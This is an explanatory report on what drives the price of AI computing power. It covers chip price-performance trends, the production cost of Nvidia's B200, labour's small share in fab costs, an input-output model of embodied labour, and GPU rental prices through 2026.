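# What Will Make Computing Power Cheaper: Automated Chip Manufacturing or Better Algorithms

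## What the price of compute is and how it has moved

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it is their largest expense. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies whose spending can be broken down, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Compute, or the results it produces, can get cheaper because chips improve, because factories make them more cheaply, because shortages ease and profit margins shrink, or because algorithms need less computation for the same result. How much each of these will contribute is an open question. Some think large further declines must wait for robots to automate mining, materials processing and chip fabrication, while others think research sped up by AI systems can deliver them sooner.

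An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations at once. Its work is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most of the world's spending on AI chips in 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 FLOP/s. Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless the precision is also given.

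Nvidia designs the chips that supply about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Most of these companies send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose factories (fabs) make nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest chip patterns. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud companies and smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent chips out by the hour.

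### Three prices

People use "the price of compute" for three different things. The first is the purchase price of computing speed, what a buyer pays for each FLOP/s of capacity. Sources usually give its inverse, price-performance, which is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* divides the theoretical peak speed of a GPU (the graphics-derived kind of processor that Nvidia sells) by its inflation-adjusted price, and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a $30,000 H100 can do about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, or 10^18 per dollar of purchase price. Buyers of thousands of chips get less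 than that per dollar, because they also pay for networking, cooling and power delivery.

The hourly rent for a chip can rise even when newer chips offer much more speed per dollar. This happened with the H100, whose rent on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Another measure is the price of a fixed AI result, such as a correct answer to a question of given difficulty. Sellers of AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the price of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. If the model uses more tokens, a task may not get cheaper even when the price per token falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that list prices per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Its data on the price per completed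 task were much thinner and did not establish a fall.

The identity that ties these prices together is:

**price of a result = operations needed × price per operation**

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, while better hardware, cheaper manufacturing, thinner margins and cheaper energy reduce the price of each one. Lower precision also makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations, but it requires both a chip that supports the shorter numbers and a method that still works with them.

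### From purchase price to rent

The price per operation depends on the rent, and economists have a standard formula for the rent of any durable asset, which they call its user cost:

**yearly rent = purchase price × (interest + physical wear + expected fall in value) + running costs**

The encyclopedia entry *user cost* traces the concept to Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who in 1967 started from the premise that an asset's price equals the present value of the rents it will earn, net of taxes and depreciation. Interest is the cost of the money tied up in the chip. Physical wear covers ageing and breakdowns, which heat makes more frequent. The expected fall in value comes from the better chips that will compete with it next year, whatever the chip's condition. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners can reduce this loss by moving old chips to less demanding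 work.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud contracts bill for AI reasoning, provides inputs for estimating the cost of an hour of GPU work. The inputs are scenario assumptions, since suppliers do not publish their costs. A server with eight GPUs costs $285,000, and networking and storage add 18%, bringing the outlay to $336,300. Spread over five years at 9.33% interest, this comes to 25.9% of the outlay a year, or about $87,200. In the formula's terms, 9.3 points of that charge are interest and 16.6 points cover wear and lost value. Operations, at 3.5% of the outlay, add $11,800 and hosting adds $20,200, for a total of about $119,000 a year. Eight GPUs that are busy 70% of the time supply some 49,000 hours of work a year, so a busy hour costs about $2.40, plus roughly 20 cents for electricity at the paper's rate. Before electricity, the hourly cost falls to $1.90 at 90%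 use and rises to $3.40 at 50% use.

The weakest of them is probably the loss of value. If the owner expects an equally fast machine to cost a third less next year, the first-year charge for lost value, ignoring wear, doubles to 33%, and the busy hour costs about $3.55. If the owner expects no fall in price, as might happen in a shortage, the same hour costs about $1.30. Published estimates of the cost of a GPU-hour vary so much partly for this reason and partly because some leave out whole terms of the calculation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which leaves out interest and assumes the chip is never idle, estimates only $0.78 an hour for a GPU that costs 120,000 yuan (about $17,000).

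Running costs matter much less than capital costs. In late 2023, *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball 2023) put the capital cost of an H100 server at $7,025 a month and its hosting at $1,871. For an ordinary server without GPUs, the two were close, at $301 and $220. Epoch AI later estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre with newer Nvidia servers would cost $8.5 billion a year in total. Its assumptions on electricity (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation, 14% overhead) imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion, so free electricity would cut the total by only 7%. How long the hardware lasts matters far more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

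A chip with the speed of an H100, rented at $2.40 an hour, supplies at most 1.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar. A job of 10^21 operations would then cost about $670 at peak speed, and more in practice because real workloads run below the peak. Halving either the number of operations or the rent would cut the peak-speed bill to about $335.

### Price-performance since 2023

The best current measure of the purchase price comes from Epoch AI, which combined its estimates of quarterly sales with prices and specifications for 24 AI chips. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch divided the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so each chip counts in proportion to spending. Average performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second to about 1.4 × 10^12. An exponential fit gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90%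 interval of 36% to 66%, and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

The bit-operation count here multiplies each operation by the number of bits in its numbers, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain on this measure, so the 49% excludes any gains developers made by switching to shorter numbers.

The growth was far from smooth. Price-performance crept up by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's. Epoch's quarterly figures imply the following averages:

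| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.33 |

Twelve quarters with one big step in them are little data for fitting an exponential. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, and the rate over the next few years depends on how soon another step of this size arrives. Data from a longer period give some support for the faster rate, though. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or a doubling about every 1.7 years.

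Epoch lists several limits. Performance is the peak on the specification sheet, but real workloads also depend on memory, networking and software. Over one year, for example, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a later item on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Prices cover only the chip or module, not the rest of the server. Every chip keeps a single price except the H100, which falls from $30,000 to $26,000 over the three years, so the series misses any later discounts or mark-ups on the others. The series also stops before 2026, although Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave the 49% figure in November of that year.

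Another limit is that Epoch's figures mix prices with costs. Epoch counts Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so it counts those at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but an unknown part of that gap is Nvidia's margin. The effect on the trend looks small. Without the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, the average for the last quarter of 2025 drops from 2.33 to about 2.18 (the remaining mix still includes a few older TPUs). Nvidia's main product lines alone improved by about 46% a year between the first quarter and the last.

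### Why the 2022 estimate was slower

In 2022, Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year, based on 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. The study was an attempt to resolve disagreement among earlier estimates, and those Epoch collected ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years per doubling. Grace (2017) had reported that computing used to get ten times cheaper in about four years, but that the same drop now seemed to take twelve.

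The 2022 and 2026 figures weight chips differently. The older study counted every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, and AI researchers didn't use most of those models. The newer series weights chips by spending, which shifted quickly to the best new product. When Epoch in 2022 looked only at the 26 GPUs in its data that AI researchers used, the doubling time shortened to 2.07 years, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Epoch suspected that part of this difference came from AI laboratories choosing better GPUs over time rather than from faster progress in hardware. The same may be true of the newer series, since its weights also reflect what buyers chose.

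The yardstick changed as well. The 2022 study measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which modern AI work mostly avoids, and so it gave no credit for the circuits that chip designers added for matrix calculations at lower precision. An estimate from 2019 by Asya Bergal, which Epoch cites, gives an idea of the stakes: GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit fused multiply-add operations. (Epoch thought her nine data points too few for confidence in the last figure.)

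Two estimates from between these dates give the same figure, 30% a year, for different quantities. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reports that performance per dollar rises about 30% a year, which doubles it in 2.6 years. Epoch AI calculated its prices by dividing the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fitted Epoch's hardware catalogue at 16-bit precision and found that the price of a unit of speed falls 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 43% more speed each year, so performance per dollar doubles in a little under two years, close to the newer series.

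The 49% annual growth rate better describes what AI companies got for their money from 2023 to 2025. It is less reliable for projections because it rests on a single change of chip generation, and Epoch's own overview of November 2026 still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the period since the early 2010s. Over ten years, growth of 49% a year multiplies the computing speed a dollar buys by 54, while a doubling every 2.46 years multiplies it by 17.

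## What an AI chip costs to make, and how much of that is labour

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, account for less than 15% of that:

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of production cost |
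|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor (logic) dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing (the remainder) | $500 | 8% |

These figures cover the chip module alone. They leave out Nvidia's research and software, and the server around the chip.

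### From quartz to processor

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz. Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to make silicon that is about 99% pure. Chemical plants then turn this silicon into a volatile compound, distil it, and recover silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Crystal growers melt the purified silicon, pull a single large crystal out of the melt and saw it into wafers 300 millimetres across. A blank wafer weighs about 130 grams. That much furnace-grade silicon is worth well under a dollar, while the blank wafer sells for roughly $100.

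A B200 contains two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each and about 72 much smaller memory dies. Together, the dies cover about a seventh of a wafer. Even if factories scrapped as much silicon as they shipped, each B200 would use about $30 of blank wafers, less than half a percent of its production cost.

In the fab, machines build the circuits in layers. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film, and others etch the wafer or deposit material where the pattern allows. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand such steps. The machines are expensive. *TechInsights' US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact* put the price of the newest type of extreme ultraviolet lithography module at $500 million before the tariffs and $604 million after them.

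Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer of the type the B200 uses costs $17,000. It has room for about 65 B200 dies, and Epoch assumes that 40% to 70% of them work. At 60%, a wafer yields 39 good dies at roughly $440 each, so the two in a B200 cost about $900, as shown in the table.

### Memory and packaging

Vertical wires connect the thin dies in each stack of high-bandwidth memory. At Epoch's central price of $15 per gigabyte, the B200's 192 gigabytes cost $2,880. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side and connects them through tiny silicon bridges. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data, testing and cutting up the finished wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more.

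Failures at this stage are costly because nobody can recover the dies or the memory from a bad package. The $1,000 for these losses corresponds to a success rate of about 79%, and it is the least certain figure in the table, with a range of $420 to $1,700. TSMC's older, simpler packaging process succeeds 95% to 99% of the time, and yields on the Blackwell version have improved since production began. At a 95% success rate, the losses would drop to about $200 and the chip would cost about $5,600.

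Memory has taken a growing share of the cost across the industry. Epoch AI combined component costs with quarterly production volumes for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Share of component spending, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounts for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if memory and the other components are at opposite ends of their ranges. The B200's 45% is lower mainly because the earlier table lists scrapped memory separately. Including it brings memory to about 57%. Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200,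 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

"Cost" in these estimates means what the chip designer pays, so it includes the suppliers' profits. TSMC's cost of revenue was 40% of its revenue in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. If TSMC earned its average margin on the B200's wafers, a $17,000 wafer cost it about $6,800 to make, and the chip's two processor dies cost it about $360.

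### From the chip to a running data centre

Analysts usually estimate the cost of a complete AI data centre per gigawatt of capacity. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The server manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

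| Estimate | Capital cost per gigawatt | Computing equipment | Building, power, cooling and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | 58% | 42% |
| Epoch AI, typical site | $44 billion | 68% | 32% |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | 69% (server racks only) | 31% |

Bernstein's total is the easiest to break down. GPUs make up 39% of it, and Nvidia's gross profit is about 29% of the total. Networking adds 13%. Mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third, including generators and turbines (6%), transformers (5%), backup power supplies (4%) and cooling (4%). The chip factories that make the GPU dies receive only $1.1 billion, or about 3%.

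Computing equipment weighs more in yearly costs than in the initial outlay, because it wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than buildings do. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of servers and networking each year for interest and depreciation, but only 13% for the facility. Applied to Epoch's $30 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion of other capital, these rates give $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year. With about $0.6 billion for electricity, equipment comes to 75% of the three items, the facility to 19% and power to 6%. (The sum is higher than the $8.5 billion a year in Epoch's own model, which uses other prices for the equipment and the building.)

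Bernstein and Foxconn both put electricity at $1.3 billion a year, about twice Epoch's estimate. Bernstein assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice Epoch's price, and its total is what a site would pay at that price if it drew its full gigawatt all year.

Wages for running the site are negligible in Bernstein's analysis. Its figure of eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex is hard to believe, but wages would still be a small share of the cost with a much larger staff. Five hundred employees at $100,000 each would add $50 million a year to a one-gigawatt site, about 0.6% of Epoch's yearly total.

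### Labour inside the fab

Labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of a TSMC wafer, and equipment makes up well over two thirds, according to *TSMC'S True Cost* (Hutcheson, 2025). The figures come from a TechInsights cost model that covers individual machines and process steps. Everything else, including the blank wafer, chemicals, gases, energy and the building, makes up less than a third. Chemicals and gases cost a fab more than silicon does, but most of their price pays for purification, so raw minerals make up a much smaller share of wafer cost.

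Scotten Jones, who developed the model, separates direct labour, the work of operators on the production line, from indirect labour, the work of engineers, technicians, supervisors and managers. Jones (2021) found in *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited* that direct labour was only 0.1% of wafer cost in Taiwan. Even quadrupling operators' wages would leave it below 1%. Indirect labour costs more, though less than one might expect.

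Fabs need few operators because they automated the handling of wafers long ago, partly to keep people away from chips that a speck of skin can ruin. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed pods of up to 25, and robot arms load the wafers into each machine. Software chooses the next machine for each pod and sends the machine its settings. Instruments measure the results so that the software or an engineer can adjust the steps that follow. People still repair machines, trace faults and improve the process.

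Hutcheson's 2% figure may be too low for TSMC as a whole. TSMC's cost of revenue in 2025 was NT$1,528 billion, and 2% of that is about $1 billion. Split among the company's more than 83,000 employees (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*), that would be about $12,000 each a year. Many of them work in research or administration, and their pay isn't counted in the cost of revenue. But even if only half worked in production, they would get $24,000 each, far less than TSMC pays an engineer. Paying half the workforce $60,000 each would take about 5% of the cost of revenue. The 2% figure might still be right for the most advanced wafers, since these need the most expensive machines.

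Whichever share is right, removing factory labour saves little. If the 2% share also held for memory and packaging, eliminating all factory workers would cut the cost of making a B200 by about $128, or 0.3% to 0.4% of its selling price. At 10%, the saving would be $640, or about 2% of the price. Both estimates are somewhat high because they apply the labour share to what Nvidia pays, which includes suppliers' profits. But packaging and testing may need more labour per dollar than wafer processing does.

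### Why TSMC's American wafers cost more

TSMC's much thinner margins in the United States seem to contradict this. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Zuhair reported in *TSMC's U.S. Expansion Crushes the Company's Chip Margins*, the main reasons are higher labour costs and depreciation, which is about four times as high per wafer as in Taiwan. But Hutcheson found that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more in Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* explains that American wages are about triple those in Taiwan, but the machines cost the same in both places. Tripling labour's 2% share of the cost would add only four percentage points to the total.

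Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing different things. Jones estimated that a fab in Arizona would cost 7% more to run than one of the same size in Taiwan, and that its smaller size (20,000 wafers a month instead of 80,000) would add another 10%. Size has little effect in his model because a smaller fab also needs fewer machines. Depreciation per wafer can quadruple only if similar machines process far fewer wafers, as in a fab that is still starting up, or if the Taiwanese fab has already written off much of its equipment. Companies usually depreciate chip-making machines over five years, building systems over ten and the building over fifteen. A machine in its sixth year may still work as well but adds no depreciation to the accounts. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) therefore examines location, fab size and depreciation status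 as separate causes of the gap.

Low output raises the labour cost per wafer in the same way. If an Arizona fab pays triple the Taiwanese wage and needs the same number of staff to make a quarter as many wafers, its labour cost per wafer is twelve times the Taiwanese level. Labour is 2% of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan, so the Arizona fab would spend the equivalent of 24% of that cost on labour. Labour can therefore add much more to the cost of a wafer at a young fab than at a mature one.

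Skilled workers also affect costs in a way their wages don't reflect, by keeping the machines running. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that if a machine breaks down at 1 a.m., engineers in Taiwan will fix it by 2 a.m., while Americans will wait until morning. The machines cost just as much when idle. If equipment is 70% of wafer cost, getting 5% more wafers from the same machines lowers the cost of each wafer by 3.3%, which is more than Hutcheson's entire labour share.

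A supply failure can also stop a fab. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at the Arizona fab's process-gas supplier that let impure gas into the plant and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit dropped from $140 million to $1.4 million. Zuhair links the decline to mounting operating costs, but such an accident is weak evidence of what a wafer normally costs.

### The labour in machines, buildings and parts

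A fab's own payroll leaves out most of the work behind a chip. Equipment dominates the cost of a wafer, but people design and assemble that equipment, and others make its lenses, pumps and motors. Jones's model reflects some of this labour. The cost of installing machines varies between countries, partly because electricians do much of the work, and maintenance contracts cost more where wages are higher. Contractors also construct the fab itself. At TSMC, they build the foundations, steel frame and walls, then install the cleanroom, piping and electrical systems, and finally connect each machine.

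Embodied labour is all of this work added together, from the mine to the finished chip. Economists calculate it with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to trace how industries supply one another. In its simplest form, with no profit, interest or rent, the price of each product equals the cost of its inputs plus the wages of the people who make it:

**p = pA + wl**

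Here p is the list of all prices, w is the hourly wage, and l lists the hours of direct labour in a unit of each product. A is a table of inputs. Each of its columns describes one product and gives the quantity of every other product that goes into a unit of it, including the part of each machine that wears out. So pA is what producers pay for their inputs. Moving pA to the left gives p(I − A) = wl, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The solution is:

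**p = wl(I − A)⁻¹**

The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ + ..., so the price is w times (l + lA + lA² + ...). The first term is the labour in the final factory, the second is the labour of its direct suppliers, the third is the labour of those suppliers' suppliers, and so on through the supply chain. The sum is finite as long as the economy can produce more of its goods than it uses up making them.

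An invented three-stage chain shows how large the later terms can be. Every worker earns $50 an hour. Making a set of machine parts from free raw materials takes 680 hours of work. Building a machine takes 20 sets of parts and 6,000 hours of assembly, and the machine wears out after making 1,000 chips. Each chip also takes 0.4 hours of work in the fab.

| Product | Direct wages | Cost of inputs | Price |
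|---|---|---|---|
| Set of parts | $34,000 | $0 | $34,000 |
| Machine | $300,000 | $680,000 | $980,000 |
| Chip | $20 | $980 | $1,000 |

In the fab's accounts, labour is 2% of the cost and machines are 98%. But wages make up the chip's entire $1,000 price: $20 in the fab, $300 in the machine factory and $680 among the parts makers. At $50 an hour, these wages pay for 0.4, 6 and 13.6 hours of work, or 20 hours in total. If robots halve the labour in the fab alone, the chip gets 1% cheaper, but if they halve it at all three stages, the price drops to $500.

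Real supply chains also contain loops, since chip-making machines contain chips. If each machine in the example needs 50 of these chips, making a chip uses up a twentieth of another one. The labour embodied in each chip, h, then satisfies h = 20 + 0.05h, which gives about 21 hours. Savings from automation also pass through this loop, because cheaper chips make the next machine cheaper.

The counter-argument is right that a 2% labour share in the fab does not limit what robots could save if they also took over machine building, construction and mining. But the equation assumes that every dollar eventually becomes somebody's wage, so it cannot be used to measure how much of a real chip's price is embodied labour.

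### What remains without wages

A more realistic equation adds a return on the money tied up in inputs, at rate r, and a term m for payments that do not reward labour in production, such as rent to the owner of a mine or extra profit from market power:

**p = (1 + r)pA + wl + m**

At a return of 10% and with m at zero, the chip in the example costs $1,173. The mark-up is more than 10% because the chip maker also earns a return on the machine maker's return. If the parts makers pay $5,000 in mineral and energy rents per set, the chip costs $121 more, or about $1,294. If all wages then disappear, only the rents and the return on them remain, and the chip costs $121, which is 91% less.

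Without rents or market power, the price in this example would fall to zero whatever the rate of return, since even a 10% return on a machine that costs nothing is zero. But interest would still matter for a long time. Owners who bought machines at the old prices would try to earn back what they paid, although competition from cheaper new machines might prevent it. Capital could also stay expensive during a robot boom. If robots and factories could quickly build more of themselves, using them to make chips would mean giving up some of that growth, and chip prices would have to cover its value.

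Automation could remove the part of energy's cost that comes from people building power stations, drilling wells and laying cables. The owners of scarce fuel, land and grid connections would still collect rent, which might rise if robots greatly increased the demand for power. The same is true of mineral deposits. Raw silicon is too cheap today for this to matter much to chips, but a far larger industry could run short of scarcer materials.

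Most of the price of an AI chip today is gross margin. On a B200 that sells for $35,000, Nvidia's gross margin is about $28,600, or 82%. Part of this pays engineers and other staff, but it isn't a cost of making one more chip. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is lower, about 73%, partly because it sells many chips inside servers and racks that earn less. If Nvidia kept the same margin in dollars, removing the entire $6,400 production cost would lower the B200's price by only 18%. If all its suppliers earned gross margins like TSMC's and also kept them, only about $2,560 of cost could be removed, or 7% of the price. Larger price cuts would require lower margins, which stay high while buyers have few good alternatives and chips are scarce.

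## Shortages, profit margins and the price rises of 2026

Chips that were two or three years old became more expensive to rent in 2026, even though newer ones did more work for each dollar of purchase price. This can happen because the supply of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. A new chip factory takes years to build, so when demand jumps, rents rise until some buyers give up. Demand can jump within a few months. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, according to SemiAnalysis.

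How far they rise depends on how easily buyers give up. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up 1%. If ε is constant and buyers take everything on offer, then:

**new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/ε)**

Suppose that users want 50% more computing at the old rent, but only 10% more is available. The ratio in the brackets is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or 1.36. The rent rises 36% if the elasticity is 1 and 86% if it is 0.5. If supply then grows 30% while demand stays the same, the rent falls 41% with an elasticity of 0.5. SemiAnalysis thinks demand is fairly inelastic for now, because it believes AI tools return five to ten times what they cost.

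This formula does not include the cost of making a chip. While supply is fixed, the gap between rent and cost goes to whoever owns the scarce step. The owner may be a cloud company with chips coming off old contracts, Nvidia, or the memory makers if memory limits how many chips Nvidia can ship. An AI company that signed a five-year lease before the rise keeps the gain.

Export controls sharply raised the price of Nvidia's hardware in China without changing what it cost to make. A rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

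### Rents through 2026

Published rent indices disagree because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts. Ornn, which also brokers computing capacity, publishes an index of transactions. Silicon Data combines about 100 sources and does not broker capacity, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Other indices track only cloud companies' posted prices.

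Measures of GPU rental prices diverged in the first quarter of 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Ornn's rental prices for most chips fell, with the H100 and B200 dropping about 23% below their January level. But SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the typical range for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.50–2.05 an hour in January to $2.00–2.70 in March. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines contract surveys with market prices and gives large cloud companies more weight, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 over the same months.

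The composite probably missed the shortage because providers seldom change their posted on-demand rates, even when they run out of chips. By February, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none, and some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200. Ornn's index price for a B200 was $2.31 an hour in early March.

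Ornn's B200 rent then rose to $4.95 in about six weeks, the venture investor Tunguz reported. Its H200 rent was between $3.47 and $3.78 in mid-June, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), and $6.53 late in the year. Between January and October, rents in Ornn's data rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, Asianet Newsable reported. Even the six-year-old A100 cost slightly more to rent than in January.

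These percentages came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose crypto fund led an investment round in Ornn. Silicon Data's index also shows a rise, but a much smaller one for the B200, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in early August. The index's H100 rent rose from just under $2 to almost $3, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which suggests that more efficient models may have raised demand for old chips by making more uses worthwhile.

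Posted prices also rose. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In the middle of that month, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index with a set of advertised rates, whose median was $3.53, or 29% higher. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found H200 listings in November that ranged from $2.09 to $13.78. The latest figures for all four chips are:

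| Measure | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median posted on-demand price, early November (Sarı) | $1.94 | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 |
| "Implied" rental price, 28 November (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)) | not given | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

EconoTimes does not identify the index or method behind its implied prices, so the second row is less trustworthy. The prices in both rows are well above any H200 or B200 rental price from the first half of the year, apart from isolated deals such as Amazon's.

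The 2026 price rise reversed only part of an earlier fall. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.45–1.95 at their low in late 2025, and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. Owners had expected prices to fall further, but some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

### The fall in November

Rents for some of the newest chips started to fall in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarised that report, an executive at one AI service provider said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Another buyer got three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below the October average. Ornn's on-demand B200 rent fell less, by 8.8% between 8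 and 24 November.

Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contract lengths, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply. For most of 2026, AI companies and large cloud companies had reserved nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, and few shorter contracts were available at any price. By November, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. An Nvidia programme was bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and new export rules had forced owners to find other tenants for about 300 megawatts.

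Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out large data centres, cut its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. It also offered, at around $5 an hour, 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had reportedly declined to keep renting. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks and falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips. Musk has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others at the time, so it had reason to know the market as both a landlord and a tenant.

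More supply explains the fall better than a collapse in demand does, because H100 and H200 rents in the implied series were still rising in late November. But a few weeks of data are not enough to be sure, and the price cuts at SpaceX started from an unusually high level.

### Memory

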